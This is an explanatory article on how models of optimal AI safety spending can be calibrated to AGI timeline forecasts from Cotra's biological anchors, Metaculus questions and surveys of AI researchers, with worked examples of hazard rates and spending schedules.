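# Calibrating models of optimal AI safety spending to biological anchors, Metaculus and researcher surveys

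## Why a spending model needs an AI forecast

Models of optimal AI safety spending are used to calculate how quickly a philanthropic funder should spend a fixed fund on making advanced AI safe. The money might go to technical research or to gaining some influence over the companies and governments that shape the technology. Most of this work only helps if it comes before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so a spending model needs a probability for each possible arrival date. From 2021, a few authors began to set those probabilities from published forecasts.

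### Spend now or invest

A hypothetical funder has $100 million and no further income. Each year it spends part of the money on AI safety and keeps the rest invested.

The case for leaving the money invested is compound growth. At a return of 5% a year, $100 million becomes about $163 million in ten years, so a funder who waits a decade can buy much more research, as long as researchers' pay doesn't rise just as fast. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell points out that money earning 7% doubles roughly every decade, and so grows about a thousandfold in a century. To justify spending a dollar today instead of waiting that long, it would have to do more good than about a thousand dollars spent then.

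A funder who saves everything for one year runs into diminishing returns, because the first grants go to the best people and projects and the last ones go to whatever is left. Suppose that the useful work done in a year equals the square root of that year's spending in millions of dollars. Then $100 million in a single year buys 10 units of work, while $25 million in each of four years buys 20. Some research also has to happen in sequence, because some questions only arise from earlier work. Trammell thinks much of this ordering problem shows up as diminishing returns anyway, since a hundred times as many workers don't get a hundred times as much done in a year.

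And then there is the chance that AGI arrives first. If it arrives with $60 million still in the fund, that $60 million has contributed nothing to the preparation. (It might still have some use in a last-minute rush or afterwards, and some of the later models allow for this.)

The *spending rate* is the share of the funder's capital spent in a year, and it depends on whether that share is measured against starting or remaining capital. A funder who starts with $100 million, earns nothing on it and spends $8 million every year always spends 8% of starting capital. By the start of the tenth year, only $28 million remains, so the same $8 million is 29% of remaining capital. A *spending schedule* sets out all planned spending, year by year or decade by decade.

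Economists have a standard way of balancing growth against diminishing returns, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928. Michael Dickens, who writes about philanthropic strategy, applies it to a cause with a single funder in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* (2020). The inputs are the investment return r, the discount rate δ (how fast future spending loses value, per year) and a number η for how steeply the value of an extra dollar falls as spending rises. The best policy is to spend a constant share of remaining capital:

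spending rate = (rη − r + δ) / η

When η is 1, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the spending rate equals the discount rate, δ, whatever the investment return. When η is 2 and the return is 5%, raising the discount rate from 1% to 4% raises the spending rate from 3% to 4.5%.

Dickens discounts the future only because money could stop doing good, for example if humanity goes extinct, a government seizes the fund, or the foundation drifts away from its values. AGI could also have this effect, by causing either a catastrophe or such abundance that nobody needs philanthropy. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043. Dickens converted this to 2.97% a year, the constant annual chance that gives a 50% chance over 23 years. A funder with η = 1 and no other reason to discount would then spend about 3% of remaining capital a year. Dickens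 treats the 2.97% as an upper bound on AI's part of the discount rate, since money may well keep some value after AGI.

Dickens derived lower figures, averaging 1.13% a year, from surveys of AI experts. At least one of those conversions looks wrong. A 50% chance of arrival between 2013 and 2050 works out to nearly 1.9% a year, but the essay gives 1.11%.

### Timeline distributions and hazard rates

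Turning a median date into one constant yearly chance discards most of the information in a forecast. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next five years and very likely in the ten after that could have the same median as someone who thinks the yearly chance is constant, but the two should spend differently.

A *timeline distribution* is the full set of probabilities, one for each possible arrival date. Write f(t) for the probability (strictly, the probability density) of arrival at time t, and F(t) for the probability that AGI has arrived by then. The *hazard rate* h(t) is the chance that AGI arrives at time t if it has not arrived before:

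h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

In a calculation that uses whole years, F is the probability that AGI arrives before a given year begins. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next three years and a 40% chance of arriving later or never.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year, f | Chance of arrival before that year, F | Chance of no AGI so far, 1 − F | Hazard rate, h |
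|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 33% |

The forecaster assigns the same probability of AGI's arrival to each year, but the hazard rate rises because each year without AGI rules out some of the possible arrival dates. Conversely, a constant hazard rate of 20% means the arrival probability falls each year, from 20% to 16% to 12.8%.

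A funder deciding how much to spend in a given year needs the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives that year if it hasn't already. At the start of year 3, that chance is one in three, and how likely AGI looked in year 1 no longer matters.

A funder should generally spend more while the discount rate is high and less as it falls, but how much more is unsettled. Under one pattern of decline that Dickens tried, the best spending rate was 0.11% today and 0.10% in the long run. In a different kind of model, which Dickens takes from Trammell, today's best spending rate can equal today's discount rate. Two modellers could therefore agree entirely about AGI and still recommend very different spending rates.

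### Why one expected date is not enough

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 5 or 20 years, and the funder learns which only after year 5. The expected date is 12.5 years away. This example uses the square-root rule from above, ignores investment returns for now, and counts the total work that the funder's $100 million buys before AGI arrives.

A funder who plans for the expected date of AGI spends $8 million a year. If AGI arrives in 5 years, this buys 14.1 units of work and leaves $60 million unspent. If AGI arrives in 20 years, it buys 35.4 units, and the money runs out seven and a half years before AGI arrives.

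Suppose the funder plans for both dates instead. A dollar spent in the first five years is certain to come before AGI, while a dollar set aside for later has only a 50% chance. Under the square-root rule, the value of the last dollar halves when spending quadruples, so the funder should spend four times as much per year in the first five years as in the next fifteen. That means about $11.4 million a year at first, then about $2.9 million a year. This schedule buys 16.9 units if AGI arrives in 5 years and 42.3 if it arrives in 20, both more than under the previous schedule.

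The best first-year spending rate depends on the spread of the possible dates as well as their average. If the possible dates were 12 and 13 years, still with even odds, the expected date would be the same, but the best first-year rate would be 8.2% of starting capital instead of 11.4%. The spread still matters when the capital earns a return. With a 5% return, the funder who plans for 12.5 years should start at an annual rate of about 5.8% of starting capital, and the funder who allows for 5 or 20 years should start at about 7.8%.

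This funder faces a 50% chance of AGI at year 5, no chance between years 5 and 20, and certain arrival at year 20 if AGI hasn't already arrived. The best schedule therefore drops sharply after year 5. Published forecasts are smoother, but they produce a milder version of the same drop.

### Patient philanthropy and the 1% figure

Before anyone built a spending model around AGI dates, the argument about when to give was mostly about patience. In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, Trammell (2018) argued that, leaving aside what a giver might learn by waiting, the choice depends roughly on whether investments grow faster than the cost of doing a given amount of good. RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, or how much people prefer a benefit sooner just because it is sooner. Market interest rates partly reflect most people's impatience, so a funder who cares equally about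 people in every century can earn a return for waiting without minding the delay.

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Other funders matter to this argument. In the simplest settings of *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later.

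When Wiblin and colleagues asked about people who expect AI breakthroughs soon, Trammell agreed that they have an important and brief opportunity to spend. But this answer applied mainly to people who expected transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within about a decade. Trammell thought the choice between spending and saving becomes ambiguous again if the wait is longer. Trammell also argued that the strong case for spending quickly comes from risks that money spent now can reduce. A 1% yearly risk of extinction that nobody could reduce would add only one percentage point to the discount rate.

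*Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens 2020) used several small models of a funder trying to make extinction less likely. The results were largely inconclusive. Giving later was better in the simplest model, while growth of the movement or heavy spending by outsiders favoured giving now. If each reduction in risk was only temporary, the funder did best to spend a share of the budget in every period. The probability of extinction made surprisingly little difference to the timing. However, none of the models included a distribution of AGI arrival dates, and AGI's arrival, unlike a steady background risk, sets a deadline for preparatory work.

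Meanwhile, a figure of about 1% a year was circulating in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), written by Benjamin Todd for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that the movement's donors were giving about $420 million a year out of roughly $46 billion in committed funds. The article calls this just over 1%. It is actually 0.9%, but the difference hardly matters because the total could easily have been off by $10 billion. A bigger problem is that $16.5 billion of the total was the expected giving of the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Without that money, the same giving comes to about 1.4%.

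This was an estimate of what donors did across all causes, including global health and AI, not a recommendation. 80,000 Hours took the low figure as one fairly weak argument for giving faster, and reported that the median target among movement leaders polled in 2020 was 3% of capital a year.

The other usual citation for 1%, MacAskill (2022), *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, fits even less well. The philosopher Will MacAskill says he is unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy and doubts that the next decade is dramatically more pivotal than the 2070s. Even so, he wants giving to rise greatly, suggests that patient funders should perhaps distribute a low single-digit percentage a year, and thinks the share should be larger for anyone who expects transformative AI within their lifetime. The number closest to 1% is in a footnote that cites two results from a very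 simple model by Trammell. In that model, a funder living at a moderately influential time should spend 2.4% of resources a year, or 0.83% if that influence will stay roughly flat for fifty years and then fall permanently to a tenth. MacAskill warns readers not to rely on either number.

The spending rate of about 1% that later AI-specific models challenged was mostly a habit. Still, nobody had yet worked out what the rate should be for a funder who takes a particular AGI forecast seriously.

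### The steps of a calibration

To get a spending rate, a modeller first chooses a forecast. The options here are biological anchors (Ajeya Cotra's 2020 method of estimating when transformative AI will arrive from the computing needs of brains and evolution), Metaculus questions, and surveys of AI researchers. A published forecast often gives only two or three points, such as a median and a quartile, so the modeller fits a distribution through them to cover the other years. The modeller then runs the spending model with that distribution and assumptions about investment returns and diminishing returns to find the spending schedule with the best expected result. Finally, the modeller reads a spending rate off the schedule, noting which years it covers and whether it is a share of starting or remaining capital.

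## Biological anchors as an input

Ajeya Cotra made the biological-anchors forecast for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive. The foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 blog post *Biological Anchors*. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) answers the narrower question of how likely it is, for each future year, that somebody can afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. It measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

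### How much computation transformative AI would need

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, because the neural networks of 2020 seemed somewhat cruder than brains. A network running at that rate would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is then

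training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per second when running at human speed, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many examples. H is the *effective horizon length*, or how many seconds of experience each example takes. It is about one second for predicting the next word of a text, but could be months for learning to master unfamiliar skills. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and the median requirement runs from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP depending on H.

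Three of her six anchors use this formula with different horizons. The other three start from the genome, a human lifetime and evolution.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain over a lifetime | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized model, seconds or minutes per example | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
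| Medium-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized model, hours or days per example | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Roughly brain-sized model, months or years per example | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement. She thought someone could defend 25% for the last row but couldn't see a case for 50%, since AI systems had already learned some of the skills that animals evolved, using a tiny fraction of the computation. By her estimate, our ancestors' brains together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP every second. The whole training run of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP. If training required as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a tiny jellyfish.

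Cotra then lowered the probability of the smallest compute requirements. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and she argued that if a similar amount of computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. So she set the probability of a requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The effect on the whole distribution is small, but all the probability removed was on requirements that would imply the earliest dates.

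She assumed that transformative AI won't arrive this century if it requires more computation than the evolution anchor. This assumption caps the probability of arrival before 2100 at 90%, however cheap computing becomes.

### From computation to a date

To turn a computation requirement into a date, Cotra projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that number to double roughly every two and a half years. Hadshar reports Cotra's other projections in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, with the cost eventually leveling off at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

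With these round numbers, a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2040, and $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10³⁰. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, this is equivalent to about 100 times as much computation in 2020, or 2.6 × 10³² FLOP. That is well above the lowest median for a brain-sized model, 10³¹, but far below the highest, 10³⁸.

The probability for a given year is the weighted share of the anchors' distributions that lies below the affordable amount:

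F(t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Cᵢ ≤ Aᵢ(t))

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor i, Cᵢ is the computation it requires, and Aᵢ(t) is the amount of computation affordable in year t after allowing for better algorithms. Computing the sum for every year gives the timeline distribution.

### The model's percentiles and Cotra's own

Cotra's best-guess inputs give probabilities of 7.7% by 2030, 9.1% by 2031, 10.6% by 2032 and 17.4% by 2036. The curve reaches about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Secondary accounts, including Astral Codex Ten, usually quote 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, which are slightly rounded values from the same curve.

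These are probabilities that the computation is affordable, not that anyone has built transformative AI by then. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra expected the curve to be too high for the first few years, when a shortage of data, testing or regulatory approval could hold up a project that had enough computation. She expected it to be too low by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found some other route. For dates 10 to 50 years away she couldn't tell which error was larger, so she used the curve as a rough forecast. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that this gave a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, close to her overall view at the time.

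By August 2022 her own view had moved well away from the model. Papers that model safety spending cite both, and the two medians are now about twelve years apart.

| Date | Model output, 2020 | Cotra's bottom line, 2020 | Cotra's own view, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 8% | – | 15% |
| By 2036 | 17% | 15% | 35% |
| By 2040 | – | – | 50% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| By 2100 | 78% | – | – |

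The most important reason for the change was that Cotra lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate everything else. If people working alone need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI tools make them ten times faster, they need only one year. Automating a single field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. And AI research seemed learnable from short tasks, so the model might not need the long-horizon training that had pushed the 2020 estimate up.

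Cotra's two-year update also corrects her estimate of the price of computation in 2020. She had used the public rental price of an outgoing chip and assumed that developers got about a third of its theoretical speed. Newer chips, bulk discounts and better use of the hardware raise the FLOP per dollar nearly tenfold, equal to about eight years of progress at her assumed rate. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

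Some evidence suggested a later date, though Cotra gave it less weight. Companies had been slower to sell useful language-model products than she expected. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how best to divide computation between model size and data also implied that a brain-sized model needs more training data than she had assumed. This second update makes sense only because Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. Some readers found it odd, since a more efficient way to train good models should make the date earlier.

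### What a spending model can take from it

Cotra's method supplies a full yearly curve, so a modeller can take hazard rates straight from it without fitting a distribution first. Cotra also published her spreadsheet with conservative and aggressive versions, so a funder who disagrees about hardware prices can change them and get a new curve. (The published spending models have used simpler inputs, such as round-number medians.)

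The 2020 percentiles work out to an average hazard rate of about 0.8% a year in the 2020s, 1.8% from 2030 to 2036, 3.0% from 2036 to 2050, and 1.8% for the rest of the century. Cotra's 2022 percentiles work out to about 2% a year before 2030, 4.4% from 2030 to 2036, 6.4% from 2036 to 2040, and 2.2% in the 2040s. These rates are simple conversions of the percentiles, and Cotra did not publish them. The 2020 rates give a funder little reason to hurry in the 2020s. Under the 2022 rates, the yearly risk of holding unspent money when AI arrives is already more than twice as high in the 2020s, peaks in the late 2030s, and then drops by about two thirds.

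Several readers of the 2022 post thought that drop was too steep. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing too fast to last. By the 2040s or 2050s, she said, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on models, and if that hadn't produced transformative AI, each further year would add less to the chance of getting it. One reader agreed that growth would slow eventually but pointed out that nobody could be confident it would slow around 2040. Allowing for that uncertainty would give a smoother curve, and a spending schedule based on it would change more gradually.

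A bigger problem for a safety funder is that the curve forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, and AI could become dangerous, or too advanced for preparatory research to matter, before then. Cotra defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, and in an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), put the threshold at economic growth about ten times faster than today's. AI researchers are usually asked in surveys when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Cotra's threshold is easier to reach in one respect, because machines that only complement human workers could be transformative.

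The probabilities can depend heavily on the definition. In a survey that Hadshar reports, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. The median forecast for transformative AI, defined there as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%, was 3.75%.

### How the inputs fared

The 2020 percentiles now mainly show what a funder could reasonably have believed in 2021. The first outside check on them came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar took the median answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered the relevant questions and put them into Cotra's model. The tournament had no question about how much computation transformative AI needs, so Hadshar left that part of the model unchanged.

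| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| Resulting probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
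| Resulting probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% |

With the tournament's inputs, the median moves to about 2090, mostly because spending grows much more slowly. But by 2023, estimates from the research group Epoch AI already contradicted the superforecasters' figures for 2024 on both the price of computation and the cost of the largest training run. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had worked from faulty price data. Cotra's figure for the price of computation was also wrong, though by less. The superforecasters expected faster progress than Cotra did only in algorithms, and their forecast there was more accurate than hers.

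In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's forecast with five years of data. She had been roughly right about spending and hardware prices, but she had projected that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they had improved by about 200%. Over ten years, that gap would compound to a difference of about 4,000-fold in what the same hardware can do.

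Cotra said this was the part of the model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities of a transformative system. Later research suggested instead that algorithms for harder tasks were improving faster, and that image classification was a simple task on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

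Astral Codex Ten puts the growth in effective computation (hardware and algorithms combined) at 10.7-fold a year, against an expected 3.6-fold. The 3.6 can only be a rough average for Cotra, who had spending double every six months until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards, but growth was clearly faster than expected. John Crox put the observed growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. With these rates, the model gives about 2030, compared with Davidson's original median of 2043.

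The strange-looking anchors distorted the result less than critics expected. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the anchors with low and high compute requirements roughly cancel out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had objected that a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, that hadn't happened by early 2026, although his expectation of earlier dates had held up well.

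Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a wide range for the computation required but single best guesses for the hardware and algorithmic trends. This criticism bears more directly on spending, because a range of possible rates for algorithmic progress would have put more probability on very early arrival, which gives a funder reason to spend quickly.

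Cotra's own forecasts have continued to move earlier. In an online exchange some time after the 2022 update, she gave a milestone well short of transformative AI a 25% chance by 2028 and a median date of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gives about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, but those are only the chances that the computation for transformative AI is affordable. By March 2026 she was working at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she wrote that the forecasts she made that January about AI's software-engineering abilities already felt much too conservative.

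## Metaculus forecasts and researcher surveys as inputs

Cotra worked out a date for transformative AI from assumptions about computing power, while Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers collect people's own estimates. A modeller who uses these estimates needs to know who answered, what event they had in mind, and how hundreds of answers were combined into one distribution.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

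Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, it merges participants' predictions into a consensus and scores participants for accuracy, which gives them a reason to update their forecasts when something changes. On a question about a date, each participant enters a probability curve over possible dates. Metaculus averages everyone's latest curves, giving newer ones more weight. The published quartiles are the dates by which the cumulative probability of this average curve reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

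Averaging participants' probability curves gives a different result from averaging their dates. If one participant is certain of 2030 and another is certain of 2060, the average curve gives each of those years a 50% chance. The average of their dates is 2045, which both rule out. The gap between published quartiles therefore reflects both how unsure each participant is and how much the participants disagree, and a modeller who has only the quartiles can't separate the two.

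### What counts as general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. The prediction market Manifold runs a copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* with the full criteria. One AI system has to be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test by text, image and audio, against judges who have instructions to ask hard questions and unmask the machine
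- control a robot that assembles a detailed model car (a 1:8 scale Ferrari, or something equivalent) from human-readable instructions
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a large question-and-answer dataset, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each.

The AI has to be a single system, not a set of specialised programs joined together, so it should be able to explain its answers or name the car parts as it works. A public demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts would settle the question. A system counts from the day someone first describes it publicly, even if a company built it earlier and kept it secret.

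Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier tests and doesn't require a robot. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four tests. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award, and score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short language puzzles that require knowledge about the world. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

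None of these tests measures an effect on the economy. In related Metaculus questions, a much smaller group of 35 forecasters expects the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That is roughly two and a half times the usual rate, well below Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, which was growth about ten times faster than today's. For a funder whose model stops when AI has transformed the world, the Metaculus date is probably too early.

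On the other hand, the formal tests might make the date too late. The mid-2026 median for weakly general AI was September 2027, and 357 forecasters expected superintelligent AI to follow about 28 months later. That would be early 2030, before the November 2030 median for general AI. Adding medians like this is rough, and the groups of forecasters differ, but it would be strange if superintelligence came before a system that can build a model car, as the general AI question requires. One explanation is that forecasters expect delays from the robotics test, or from waiting for somebody to run all four tests on one system.

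### The quartiles since 2022

| Date of reading | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2022 | – | mid-2057 | – |
| 6 October 2022 | 2030 | 2040 | 2072 |
| 2023 | – | October 2031 | – |
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
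| March 2026 | – | September 2032 | – |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The mid-2057 and October 2031 medians come from The Decoder, and the March 2026 one comes from a copy of the question page at Longterm Wiki. The forecast in the last row is probably from between mid-May and July 2026, because the copy of the Metaculus page from late October shows the same figures as one from 26 July. It therefore leaves out whatever forecasters learned in the autumn.

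The largest change in the Metaculus median came between early 2022 and 2023, when it moved about 25 years earlier. Since then it has moved back and forth between 2030 and 2032. It was January 2032 in December 2024, April 2030 by February 2025, and July 2032 by August. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company's blog, found a similar pattern among individual forecasters. Most of those it tracks moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

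The spread has changed more steadily. The middle half of the distribution covered 42 years in October 2022 and eight and a half by mid-2026. Very late dates have almost disappeared too, with a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199 as of August 2025.

The effect on a spending model is large. The October 2022 quartiles imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year until 2040 and 2% after that. The mid-2026 quartiles imply about 15% a year until late 2030 and 11% from then until late 2036. These are simple averages between the published points, whereas modellers usually fit a smooth curve, such as a log-normal. A funder who calibrated a model in 2022 and never updated it would be using roughly a quarter of the current near-term hazard rate.

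### Early surveys and the 2050 median

Before the large surveys of AI researchers, the usual source for an expert median was a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. AI Impacts (2015) describes a database of 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, 888 of which came from one informal online poll. Ten surveys had asked directly when human-level AI would arrive, and the six that asked for the year with a 50% chance all had medians between 2040 and 2050. A later version, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), covers twelve surveys and gives a range of 2035 to 2050, apart from one in 2016. By January 2024, AI Impacts knew of 20 surveys, and the range had widened to 2035 to 2074.

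A median of 2050 was at the late end of the early surveys, many of which were small. AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* lists a survey of 35 people at a 2011 conference on the impacts of AGI (median 2050) and another of 37 people whom one blogger interviewed (median 2035). The oldest survey it lists, from 1972, had 67 respondents and a median forecast of 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts warned against reading much into the agreement between surveys, which it took mostly as evidence that people talk to each other and hear the same famous predictions.

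The best known of these early surveys is *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 both overall and among people from a conference on AGI, and 2048 among people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. A few very late answers can move the mean by decades but barely affect the median, so a modeller should use the median.

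An old survey also needs a correction for the years that have since passed without human-level AI. The AGI conference group gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2065. A funder in 2022 who accepted these figures should have removed the first 10% and rescaled the rest, which moves the median from 2040 to about 2043.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

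*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's, so the forecast dates should be later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, expanding it from two publication venues to six in 2023.

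Some respondents instead got questions about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both milestones are about feasibility, so neither requires employers to use the machines.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
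| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Each survey's date estimates come from fewer people than its headline number of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about HLMI and 774 answered questions about full automation. In 2016, the numbers were 259 and 97.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, to each respondent's three points and then averaged the curves. This resembles Metaculus's method, except that the survey gives every answer the same weight. The choice of method matters a little. In the 2016 survey, the average curve reached 50% in 2061, while the median of the individual answers was 2057.

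Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. The median dates for 32 narrower tasks in the same surveys moved earlier by only one year on average. The release of ChatGPT between the surveys is the obvious explanation for the HLMI shift. Given the small change for narrower tasks, either respondents saw a new path from narrow skills to general ones, or the shift was partly due to mood.

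Both 2023 forecasts imply nearly constant hazard rates. For HLMI, the 10% and 50% points imply about 2.6% a year up to 2027 and 2.9% from then to 2047. For full automation, the rate is about 0.7% throughout. Grace and colleagues didn't publish these rates, but they can be calculated from the published percentiles. Cotra's 2020 curve starts below 1% a year and rises to about 3%. A funder who used the 2023 survey would have had more reason to spend in the 2020s than one who used Cotra's model, although the two medians are only a few years apart.

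### How the wording changes the date

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent person would give matching answers to both.

In 2023, respondents asked for dates put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities put the same chance on it within 34 years. Asking for dates also produced earlier forecasts in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate, so the combined figure of 24 years gives them equal weight.

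The gap between HLMI and full automation is much larger, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. It is also harder to explain, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's difficult to see which occupation they couldn't do. Respondents were assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking two different kinds of people.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. The question about full automation came after several about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and after respondents had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these examples may have made full automation seem harder. In a 2024 preprint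 of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add that respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

The effect on a spending rate is easy to see with Dickens's conversion of a median into one constant yearly chance.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance | Constant yearly chance |
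|---|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents supply dates | 17 | 4.0% |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 24 | 2.8% |
| HLMI, respondents supply probabilities | 34 | 2.0% |
| Full automation, both versions combined | 93 | 0.7% |

In the simplest case of Dickens's formula, the last column is also the best spending rate. Answers from the same population of researchers, in the same month, would then support spending anything from 0.7% to 4% of remaining capital a year. Modellers who use "the survey median" nearly always mean the combined HLMI figure. This is defensible, since HLMI is closer to what people usually mean by AGI and has more than twice as many respondents, but a funder should know that this choice favours earlier spending.

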